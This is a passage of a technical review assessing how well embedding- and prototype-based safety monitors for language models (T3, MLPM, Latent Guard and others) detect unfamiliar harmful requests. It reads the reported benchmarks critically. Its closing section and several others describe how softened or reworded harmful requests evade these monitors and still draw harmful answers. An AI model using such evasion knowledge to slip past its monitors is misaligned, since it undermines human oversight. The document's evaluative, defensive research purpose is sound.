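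The mix of requests will also differ. CLINC150's test set has 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 4,500 in-scope ones. At Podolskiy and colleagues' FPR95 of 7.3%, the detector sets aside 927 out-of-scope requests and 225 in-scope ones, so about 80% of what it sets aside is out of scope. If only 1 request in 100 were out of scope, the same detector would set aside 93 out-of-scope requests and 495 in-scope ones in every 10,000, and the share would drop to 16%. The tests also don't include people trying to make their requests look familiar, as some users of an AI system will.

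An operator can get a more relevant figure by holding out one purpose within a familiar topic. For example, they could remove every stored example about breaking into accounts, keep the ordinary questions about passwords and lost logins, and measure how many break-in requests fall outside the distance limit. Removing a whole topic, as in the malware test suggested earlier, would mostly test the easier case of detecting an unfamiliar topic.

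## Is distance from the safe examples evidence of harm?

A monitor that detects a new kind of request still needs a rule for handling it. Some monitors store only safe examples and treat anything unlike them as a threat. This approach is attractive because any operator can collect ordinary requests, but nobody can list every future kind of misuse.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the fullest case for this approach, with a monitor called T3 that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

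1. Safe requests occupy a concentrated region of embedding space.
2. Harmful requests lie outside that region.
3. A request's distance from safe examples therefore reveals harm, without any list of harms.

The conclusion also needs harmless requests of a new kind to land inside the region. Bayes' rule shows why. If "far" means beyond the monitor's distance limit, then

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{far})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{far})}=\frac{P(\text{far}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{far}\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

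If 60% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones are far from the safe examples, being far away multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 20. If 60% of both are far away, distance is not evidence either way. If harmless requests are far away more often than harmful ones, distance is evidence of safety.

### Are safe requests concentrated?

Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of chatbot instructions, as lists of 1,024 numbers. The prompts' distances from their mean closely followed the curve for a Gaussian cloud, with 90% of the prompts in a thin shell. But this doesn't show whether Alpaca prompts and forbidden prompts lie in different places. A large class tends to form such a shell around its own mean, as in the earlier 1,024-dimension example, so a collection of forbidden prompts would probably do the same.

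Chen, Kur and colleagues provide better support in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each hidden state of a language model into a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all the numbers are zero, and each ideally stands for one concept. They sorted about 206,000 safe examples per model into clusters. Each list had 16,384 numbers, but in five models about 18 to 40 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within a typical cluster. So safe use does look concentrated, though in many thin clusters rather than one region.

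### How T3 measures distance

The premise that harmful requests lie away from the safe examples is more doubtful. Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, but a user who wants forty fake café reviews can ask for them in ordinary language. In the conference slides, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues make the more cautious claim that harmful prompts "tend to deviate".

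T3 tests the idea with more elaborate measures than distance to a mean. It embeds each prompt with three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and computes four neighbourhood measures from each embedding. Two use a ball around each stored safe example, with a radius equal to the distance to that example's $k$-th nearest stored neighbour. The other two use a ball around the new request, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other requests in the same test batch.

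Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the stored safe examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k$ is 1. Two ordinary requests arrive at 1.5 and 2.4, and an odd one arrives at 10. The table shows the measures for the request at 2.4 and for the odd request, with and without a similar request at 10.5 in the batch.

| Measure | Ordinary request | Odd request, with a similar one | Odd request, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
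| Precision: is it inside any stored example's ball? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density: share of stored examples' balls that contain it, divided by $k$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall: share of stored examples inside its own ball | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coverage: is any stored example inside its own ball? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Precision and recall don't mean the same thing here as they do for flagged requests. The three encoders give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a model of how these numbers vary among safe prompts and flags a new prompt if its numbers are unlikely under that model. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped distributions, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe points.

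The last column of the table shows a weakness when the odd request arrives alone. Its ball has to extend to the ordinary requests, so it includes a stored example and coverage rises to 1. A benchmark puts hundreds or thousands of similar harmful texts into the same test, which keeps their balls small and free of safe examples, but the first request for a new scam may arrive alone. Much of T3's performance depends on the rest of the batch, since removing recall and coverage raised its error rate on four test sets from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

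### What T3 scored

Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca and similar collections and tested it on 18 benchmarks. The best-known results come from OffensEval and Davidson, two sets of offensive and hateful tweets. At 95% recall, the researchers report false-positive rates for T3 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", a guard model called DuoGuard.

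Other baselines in the same results did better than DuoGuard. Google's Perspective API scored 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson, and the guard model PolyGuard scored 53.2% and 22.2%. T3 still has a large lead over Perspective on OffensEval, but on Davidson it leads by a factor of three, instead of the eighteen it had over DuoGuard. On a third set, comments from news sites, Perspective did slightly better than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

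It is also unclear what these percentages measure. The paper defines the rate as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. But in one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, T3's rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and doesn't match any whole number out of 250. The rates on other small sets also match whole numbers of harmful prompts. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it passes 95% of safe ones, the version of FPR95 that the novelty tests above mostly used. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval tweets while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That is still a strong result, but 2.0% is not its false alarm rate.

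AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table compares the SVM version of T3 with PolyGuard and two plain distance scores from the paper's appendix. The first two rows use tweets, and the others use mostly requests or instructions to a chatbot.

| Harmful texts from | T3 | PolyGuard | Plain nearest neighbours | Plain Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
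| Davidson | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

T3 does best on tweets, but PolyGuard beats it on the last four sets. The Gaussian-mixture version does better on three of those four, scoring 0.83 on MaliciousInstruct, 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.68 on XSTest, though it still trails PolyGuard.

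The plain distance scores contradict the premise that distance from the safe examples indicates harm. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on AdvBench was 0.27, which means that in 73% of pairs of one harmful and one safe prompt, the harmful prompt was closer to the safe examples. A likely reason is that many harmful requests are short, plain instructions, which are very typical of chatbot prompts, while the safe collections also contain long and unusual prompts.

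T3's results also depend on the encoder. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the tweet tests with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, T3's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. They point out that T3 still beat the other distance methods, but an operator can't assume that a newer, larger encoder will improve T3's results.

### Harm, or a different kind of text?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different collections. The safe ones are instructions and questions for an assistant, and in T3's best results the harmful ones are tweets. A program that could detect tweets but not hate would also do very well.

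Prompt collections are generally easy to tell apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts, including Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts. Their AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower, depending on the language model, when the test prompts came from a collection left out of training. These classifiers were trained on both harmless and malicious prompts, so the drop doesn't measure T3. But it shows how much a score can depend on the source of a text, even when the training labels concern only harm.

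Removing the effect of the source is difficult. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the collection, overall accuracy on left-out collections fell by 1.75 points, with a rise of 21 points on one collection and a fall of 34 on another. Deleting random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a collection seem to overlap with those that indicate harm.

The same doubt applies to T3's results in specialised fields. T3's AUROC was above 0.99 on harmful prompts about code and human resources, without examples specific to either field. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm leaves a consistent geometric signature. However, they compared the harmful human-resources prompts with general safe prompts, not with harmless questions about human resources. A monitor that flagged everything about human resources would have scored similarly. T3's scores also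 varied little across English and 14 other languages. Its scores were as high in English as in the others, so a foreign language can't fully explain these results, but a difference in style still could.

Two further tests leave open whether T3 detects harm or only differences in subject and style. In one, 46 jailbreak prompts disguised harmful requests as a student's questions ("I am studying chemistry…"), and T3 separated them from safe Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues take this as proof that T3 can detect harm in disguise. It may instead have detected the disguise, since the test included no genuine student questions. In the other test, the safe and harmful examples both came from hh-rlhf, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which people chose the better one. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5, no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame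 the "safe" examples, which contain a lot of profanity. The labels are also poor, because a rejected response may be worse without being harmful. Still, this was the test in which subject and style differed least, and T3 could not tell the two sets apart.

Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test by including the safe parts of their benchmarks in the safe set. Their monitors read a language model's hidden state at the end of its response. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance from the safe examples had an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. So distance can help detect harm even when style is a less useful clue. A linear classifier that had also seen unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. The gap was wider at a threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs, where Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of unsafe inputs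 and the classifier caught 90% to 96%.

### Harmless requests that look unusual

T3's over-refusal test partly answers the objection about style, because its harmless and toxic prompts both come from one benchmark, OR-Bench. The harmless ones are prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93, slightly above DuoGuard's. But Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, so such prompts were no longer unusual to it. The result suggests that T3 can learn a difficult boundary if the operator supplies examples from the safe side. It doesn't show how the general version handles harmless prompts of a kind it wasn't fitted on.

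The error rates on OR-Bench are also hard to interpret as over-refusal rates. T3's was 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard. T3's figure matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, so it probably measures how often T3 missed harmful prompts, and the paper's claim of a 75% reduction in over-refusals doesn't follow from it.

Most over-refusal tests would miss the problem anyway. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, distinguishes two kinds of harmless prompts that guards wrongly flag. The first kind shares words or topics with forbidden prompts. The second is close to no forbidden topic but is flagged for something like odd formatting. XSTest and OR-Bench cover the first kind. XSTest, for example, includes the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The trained guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning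 with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags only 4% of such prompts. The eel-pie recipe in Morse code is of the second kind, which these tests don't cover.

Chen and colleagues tested such requests more directly by adding two harmless collections that the safe set lacked, everyday sentences to complete and ordinary conversations with an assistant. Their monitor works much like a prototype-based monitor with many safe prototypes. It finds the nearest cluster of safe examples and measures the distance to its centre, using only the features that are most often active. Its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the language model, and it wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless inputs. On three of the six models the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that unsafe inputs tended to be closer to the safe examples than harmless ones were.

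Chen and colleagues remedied this by adjusting the score separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The adjustment works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs fall into different clusters. However, the adjusted monitor no longer relies on safe examples alone, and it needs a sample of the new harmless traffic, which an operator has only once that traffic starts to arrive.

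### What an average of safe examples can't show

The simplest safe-only rule, which Kadadekar tested, scores a response by its cosine similarity to the average safe response. A recently proposed detector for hidden, triggered behaviour in language models relies on this score.

A proof shows that safe examples can't settle whether the rule works. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the safe and unsafe means. The average safe score minus the average unsafe score is

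$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2-\mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert}.$$

On average, the rule ranks responses in the right direction if $\Delta$ is positive, but the sign of $\Delta$ depends on $\mu_u$, which can't be determined from safe examples. Say half the safe responses are at (0.6, 0.8) and half at (0.6, −0.8). Their mean is (0.6, 0), and each one's similarity to it is 0.6. If the unsafe responses are at (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), their similarity is 0.28, and the rule ranks every safe-unsafe pair correctly. If they are instead at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), their similarity is 0.96, and the rule ranks every pair backwards, even though the safe examples are the same. Kadadekar proves that two such unsafe distributions exist for any safe distribution whose mean has a length between 0 and 1.

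If the operator has some unsafe examples, they can score a response by its dot product with $\mu_s-\mu_u$. The average safe score is then higher than the average unsafe score by $\lVert\mu_s-\mu_u\rVert^2$, which can't be negative, though the score may still separate the classes poorly.

Kadadekar then measured both rules with four encoders on three collections. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0. Kadadekar held the subject fixed by using only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response to a prompt was safe and the other was not. AUROC here is the chance that a safe response scores higher than an unsafe one. The ranges cover the four encoders.

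| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

Similarity to the safe average scores between 0.457 and 0.545 on the human-labelled data and is clearly backwards on Aegis, where unsafe responses tend to be closer to that average than safe ones. Character count works better on two of the three collections. The safe and unsafe means point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.825 to 0.999. The unsafe mean is often longer, which indicates that the unsafe responses are more similar to one another than the safe ones are, as on Aegis.

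Before matching for subject, Kadadekar could use the prompt alone to predict whether a response was safe, with an AUROC of up to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. After matching, these fell to at most 0.548 and exactly 0.500, respectively. Aegis had no such matching, and the prompt alone still gave 0.621 to 0.649 there, so part of the 0.754–0.793 AUROC on Aegis probably comes from the subject. The subject is legitimate evidence for a monitor that reads requests, but it does little to help the monitor distinguish between two requests on the same subject with different intents.

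Even the better rule rejects far too many safe responses to be usable as a filter. With thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted 15% to 26% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, while the rule based on similarity to the safe average accepted 4% to 6%. On BeaverTails, neither rule accepted more than 10% of the safe responses.

A sample of unlabelled traffic can replace the unsafe examples, but it works poorly when little of the traffic is unsafe. If a share $\pi_u$ of the traffic is unsafe and the safe part resembles the stored safe examples, subtracting the traffic mean from the safe mean gives $\pi_u(\mu_s-\mu_u)$, which points from the unsafe mean towards the safe mean. This signal shrinks as $\pi_u$ falls, but the noise doesn't. When about half the responses were unsafe, the method recovered much of the gain, with an AUROC of 0.581 to 0.668 on the human-labelled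 collections. At 5% unsafe, the AUROC was 0.481 to 0.533. Replacing the unlabelled sample with 105 labelled unsafe responses on BeaverTails and 634 on PKU-SafeRLHF gave 0.571 to 0.693. Real chatbot traffic usually contains much less than 5% misuse, so a small set of labelled harmful examples is more useful to an operator than a large sample of traffic.

### Why both results can be right

Kadadekar limits the finding to cosine similarity with a single mean and says that it doesn't rule out density methods, which estimate where the safe examples lie. In the proof's example, each unsafe response is 0.63 from the nearest safe one in the backwards case and 0.36 in the other case. A monitor that flagged any response more than 0.2 from the nearest safe one would catch the unsafe responses in both cases. The mean is misleading because it lies at (0.6, 0), where there are no safe responses.

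T3 avoids this error because it looks at neighbourhoods. But if the unsafe responses were at (0.6, 0.8), on top of the safe ones, no method that uses only safe examples could catch them. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own theory. More safe data shows more precisely where safe inputs lie, but it can't show whether unsafe inputs lie elsewhere.

T3's best scores come from comparing different kinds of text, while Kadadekar compared answers to the same prompt. T3 did no better than guessing on the hh-rlhf pairs, and the sleeper-agent detector that Kadadekar criticises worked on responses whose topic differed from that of the safe ones. Distance from safe examples seems mainly to measure how much a text differs in kind from those examples, and it indicates harm when harmful texts also differ in kind.

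A safe-only monitor is therefore likely to misjudge the request for fake café reviews, because a distance limit wide enough to allow ordinary questions about cafés will probably allow that request too. The closest evidence is T3's performance on BeaverTails. If its error rates are the share of harmful texts missed, the better version caught only 22% of the harmful texts while flagging 5% of safe ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes similar real cases, in which requests for help with gambling passed a company's guardrail.

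The Morse recipe has the opposite problem, because the monitor flags it just for being unusual. How much a flag should worry the operator depends on the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which is the share of harmful requests flagged divided by the share of harmless requests flagged. On OffensEval the ratio is about 98% to 5%, or 20, so if one request in a thousand is harmful, about one flagged request in fifty would be. On BeaverTails the ratio is about 4, and at the same rate of harm, roughly one flagged request in 230 would be harmful. Both estimates assume that harmless requests keep resembling the stored examples. If people started sending recipes in Morse code and the monitor flagged half of all harmless requests, the BeaverTails ratio would fall to 0.4, and a flagged request would be less likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

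## Which unfamiliar harmful requests still get the right verdict?

A monitor can classify a request correctly without detecting that it is new. If a language model represents harmfulness similarly across subjects, prototypes built only from requests about fraud and account break-ins may also catch a request for malware.

In the two-prototype example, the monitor can judge an unfamiliar harmful request correctly if the first number rises with harm and the second varies with the subject. The safe prototype is still at (0, 0) and the harmful one at (2, 0), so a malware request at (2, 50) is far from both. With squared distances and a shared covariance, its log-odds are 4, the same as for the harmful prototype, so the monitor gives it a 0.98 probability of harm. This rule ignores the second number, which was a weakness for the recipe in Morse code but helps here because only the subject is new.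 With unsquared distances, the probability falls to 0.51, still on the harmful side. A monitor with a distance limit of 5 would abstain, so a limit prevents some correct verdicts as well as some wrong ones.

All of this depends on the new harm getting a high first number. Zhao and colleagues found clusters of harmful instructions, which is some reason to expect that it will. But the direction of harm may vary between kinds of risk, so how much transfers has to be measured.

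### MLPM on other datasets

Chrabąszcz and colleagues built four versions of MLPM, with prototypes made from the prompts in Aegis, ToxicChat (real queries to a public chatbot), WildGuardMix, or all three together. They tested each version on the same eight prompt sets. The table gives F1 with OLMo2 as the underlying model. The last column averages F1 over the five sets that supplied no prototypes (HarmBench, OpenAI's moderation set, SimpleSafetyTests, WildJailbreak and XSTest). The bottom row gives the F1 of a monitor that flags every prompt, calculated from the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each set.

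| Prototypes from | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.2 | 72.8 | 79.4 | 83.4 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 89.2 | 76.5 | 88.5 | 93.4 |
| All three | 89.9 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| (Flag everything) | 78.7 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 80.7 |

On each of the first three test sets, MLPM does best with prototypes from the matching collection and loses between 1 and 11 points with prototypes from one of the others. This loss is fairly mild, but it is larger on some other models. On Mistral, for example, the WildGuardMix score falls from 87.6 with matching prototypes to 66.7 with ToxicChat's.

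Some of the high scores are less impressive when compared with the bottom row, which shows the results of flagging every prompt. More than 90% of WildJailbreak's prompts are harmful, so flagging everything scores 95.0 there, while MLPM with Aegis prototypes scores 96.1. On the five other sets, the same monitor averages 83.4, less than three points above flagging everything.

HarmBench is easier to interpret because all 239 of its prompts are harmful, so F1 converts directly into recall. With WildGuardMix prototypes, MLPM caught 97% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the language model. With Aegis prototypes it caught 62% to 83%, and with ToxicChat prototypes 52% to 63%. Some of this gap may come from the threshold, because most ToxicChat prompts are harmless and a monitor fitted to them may flag less readily. Still, an operator with only ToxicChat examples would have missed more than a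 third of HarmBench on every model.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that MLPM generalises better to unseen threats than two simpler detectors that read hidden states. It had the best average in eleven of the twelve comparisons that used a single training collection. The exception was OLMo2 with Aegis examples, where one of the simpler detectors caught 89% of HarmBench and MLPM caught 63%.

More examples didn't always help. Compared with using WildGuardMix alone, pooling all three collections raised the OLMo2 score on ToxicChat by five points but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation set by more than five. The collections differ on what counts as harmful, and MLPM represents all their harmful examples with a single average per layer.

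### How new were the harms?

These tests vary the prompts' source, style and labelling policy much more than the kinds of harm. WildGuardMix covers violence, hate speech, sexual content, fraud, cyberattacks, private information and several other subjects, and most prompts in the other sets fall under one of these. Some of the same people built both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

Some test prompts are near-copies of training prompts in another dataset. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, found that 10.2% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a later version of Aegis, had at least 90% word overlap with a WildGuardMix training prompt, leaving out common words such as "the". No WildGuardMix test prompt overlapped that much with an Aegis 2.0 training prompt. This may partly explain why WildGuardMix prototypes do so well on Aegis while Aegis prototypes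 do worse on WildGuardMix, though WildGuardMix also deliberately includes more kinds of adversarial prompt.

So a score on another dataset mostly shows that MLPM can handle familiar harms in a different collection. It can't show how MLPM would handle a harm that none of these collections lists.

### The underlying model's safety training

Some of MLPM's ability to transfer comes from the language model it reads. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran MLPM on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, always with WildGuardMix prototypes. The averages below are calculated from their results on each of the seven other prompt sets.

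| Model | WildGuardMix, base | WildGuardMix, instruction-tuned | Other seven, base | Other seven, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 82.6 | 88.0 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.4 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| OLMo2 7B | 84.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.3 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 85.9 |

Instruction tuning adds 1 to 5 points on WildGuardMix and 5 to 11 points on the other sets. For OLMo2, nearly all of the gain comes from the first stage of tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. That stage raises the average over all eight sets from 80.0 to 89.6, and the later stages add less than a point.

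A plausible explanation is that safety training gives many kinds of harm a common feature in the language model's hidden states, which the prototypes then capture. If so, the monitor can catch a harm missing from the policy set because the model's developer trained the model to refuse such requests. That training would not help the monitor catch a kind of misuse that neither the operator nor the developer has thought of, and none of these datasets contains one.

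How well MLPM handles unfamiliar harmless prompts also depends on the model. On the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, it flagged none of the questions in MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. On a Llama model of the same size retrained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek, it wrongly flagged 51%. An operator who switches models should therefore repeat the tests, even if the stored prompts stay the same.

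### Removing whole topics

A stricter test is to remove every example of one kind of harm from the training data, then test the model on requests involving that harm. Islam and Surdeanu did this with a guard model that doesn't use prototypes, so their results can only suggest what a prototype-based monitor would do.

Islam and Surdeanu built a small guard, with 86 million parameters, that labels prompts as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible. They trained it once on all of WildGuardMix and once without four randomly chosen topics. The table gives F1 on each of those topics.

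| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without these four |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard's performance held up almost perfectly on three of the four topics, but each of those three had similar categories that stayed in training, while copyright had none. The training categories included one for causing material harm through misinformation, one for defamation and encouraging unsafe actions, one for hate speech and one for cyberattacks.

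The guard appears to have missed most harmful copyright requests once it had no examples of them. Its two copyright scores match 24 and 14 correct verdicts on 31 harmful prompts with no harmless ones mixed in, which would mean its recall fell from 77% to 45%. MLPM's published error rate for copyright, 12.90%, also fits 31 prompts. Islam and Surdeanu call the lower score, 62.2, reasonable for a topic the guard had never seen.

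Copyright requests also differ from the others in that their wording sounds harmless, which probably matters more than the lack of related topics. A request for the full text of a chapter reads like any other request for text, and the harm depends on who owns the chapter. Even with full training, the guard was worse at marking the unsafe words in copyright prompts (an F1 of 47.7) than in prompts on any other topic. The request for fake café reviews is similar, because its words describe an ordinary writing task.

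The researchers also hid the words that the guard had marked as most suspicious and ran it again. With the top three hidden, F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix, and from 83.6 to 46.9 on Aegis 2.0, which the guard hadn't trained on. Some fall is expected, because hiding words such as "steal" removes some of the harm along with the clue. But the larger fall on Aegis 2.0 suggests that the guard relies heavily on a few openly harmful words when it moves to other data. Islam and Surdeanu think the guard has learned higher-level signs of unsafe behaviour instead of words tied to a topic. Both could be true, since a word like "steal" signals harm in many topics.

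In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested guard models, but they removed harms from a list rather than from the training examples. They gave each guard an item already known to be unsafe and a list of harm categories with a random half removed, and the guard had to classify the harm as on or off the list. The guards may have been trained on many examples of the missing harms, so the test measures whether they detect a gap in the list. ProGuard is their own guard model for text and images, with versions of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores.

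| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-3B | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 31.8 | 35.7 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI moderation set (text) | 27.5 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 67.9 |
| ProGuard's text set | 17.1 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 43.2 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| ProGuard's text-and-image set | 30.4 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 60.3 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 19.4 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
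| ProGuard's image set | 15.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |

The two general-purpose models, both since superseded, tended to assign an unlisted harm to one of the listed categories, much as a nearest-prototype rule does. ProGuard did better, but Yu and colleagues had also removed categories from the list at random during its training and rewarded it for detecting that a harm was unlisted. Even so, if half the items in a test were off the list, a guard that always answered "not on the list" would score about 67. ProGuard-7B reaches that level on only two of the seven sets, though the exact share of unlisted items depends on which categories were removed.

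A guard can fail this test and still give the right verdict. When the task was only to say whether Aegis 2.0 prompts were safe or unsafe, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and ProGuard-7B all scored between 82 and 84. A guard that files a new scam under "violence" still flags it, but the operator doesn't learn that a new scam exists. A monitor with a single average for all harmful requests can't report that either.

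### Small edits to familiar text

Unfamiliar wording is a separate problem from unfamiliar subjects. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, tested whether prototypes make text classifiers harder to fool, and the results looked encouraging. The researchers replaced the usual final layer of three language models of that period (BERT, BART's encoder and Electra) with 2 to 64 prototypes. The classifier measured a text's distance to every prototype, and another layer turned the distances into a label. Unlike the averages in MLPM, these prototypes were learned during training, along with the encoder's last layer.

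The texts were film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. Five automated attacks replaced words with near-synonyms or altered individual characters until the classifier's label changed. The edits were small and meant to preserve meaning, and the edited texts had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, as measured by a separate embedding model.

Prototypes lowered the attackers' success rate in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For BERT, the average success rate across the five attacks fell from 89% to 60% on film reviews, from 60% to 40% on news and from 31% to 21% on encyclopedia entries.

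Robustness also depended heavily on the settings. Sourati and colleagues reported results for the configuration that resisted the attacks best. When they reused edits that had fooled other models, the best prototype version beat the plain model in 93.7% of conditions, but the average over all configurations did so in only 31.2%. Plain models trained on edited examples beat the prototype versions in 71.2% of conditions. The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance made little difference. Prototype models were less robust when training pulled the examples tightly around their prototypes, and when there were only two prototypes in total.

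MLPM uses two prototypes at each layer, and so does Latent Guard. Neither trains its encoder or learns a final layer over distances to many prototypes. So the study supports prototype-based classification in general more than it supports these monitors.

Geometry explains why a prototype rule can tolerate small edits at all. If an edit moves an embedding by a distance $\delta$, its distance to each prototype changes by at most $\delta$, so

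$$\left|\,\big[d(h',\mu_{\text{safe}})-d(h',\mu_{\text{harm}})\big]-\big[d(h,\mu_{\text{safe}})-d(h,\mu_{\text{harm}})\big]\right|\le 2\delta,$$

where $h'$ is the embedding after the edit. A request that is 3 units closer to the harmful prototype than to the safe one keeps its label under any edit that moves it by less than 1.5 units. But the encoder determines how far an edit moves the embedding, and a tiny change in the text can produce a large move. In one of the study's examples, an edit that turned "saint" into "street" moved an encyclopedia entry about a Welsh saint from prototypes for people to prototypes for places.

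### The same aim, stated less openly

People who reword a forbidden request usually do more than swap synonyms, and they may leave the aim implied. Karne measured how this affects safety monitors, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differed only in how openly they stated the aim. Language-model judges checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this, though the two people had more trouble telling direct versions from blunt ones.

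The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, complied more often when requests were worded less bluntly. It answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form, where a request counts as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. In all, it refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. Two graders judged those answers as responses to the original requests, and both found harmful content for 297 of the 344, so the softer wording usually still drew a harmful answer.

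Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The recall figures are for the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a form that the model answered.

| Monitor | Reads | Recall, requests the model refuses | Recall, requests it answers | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | hidden states | 66% | 24% | 261 |
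| Linear probe | hidden states | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | hidden states | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |

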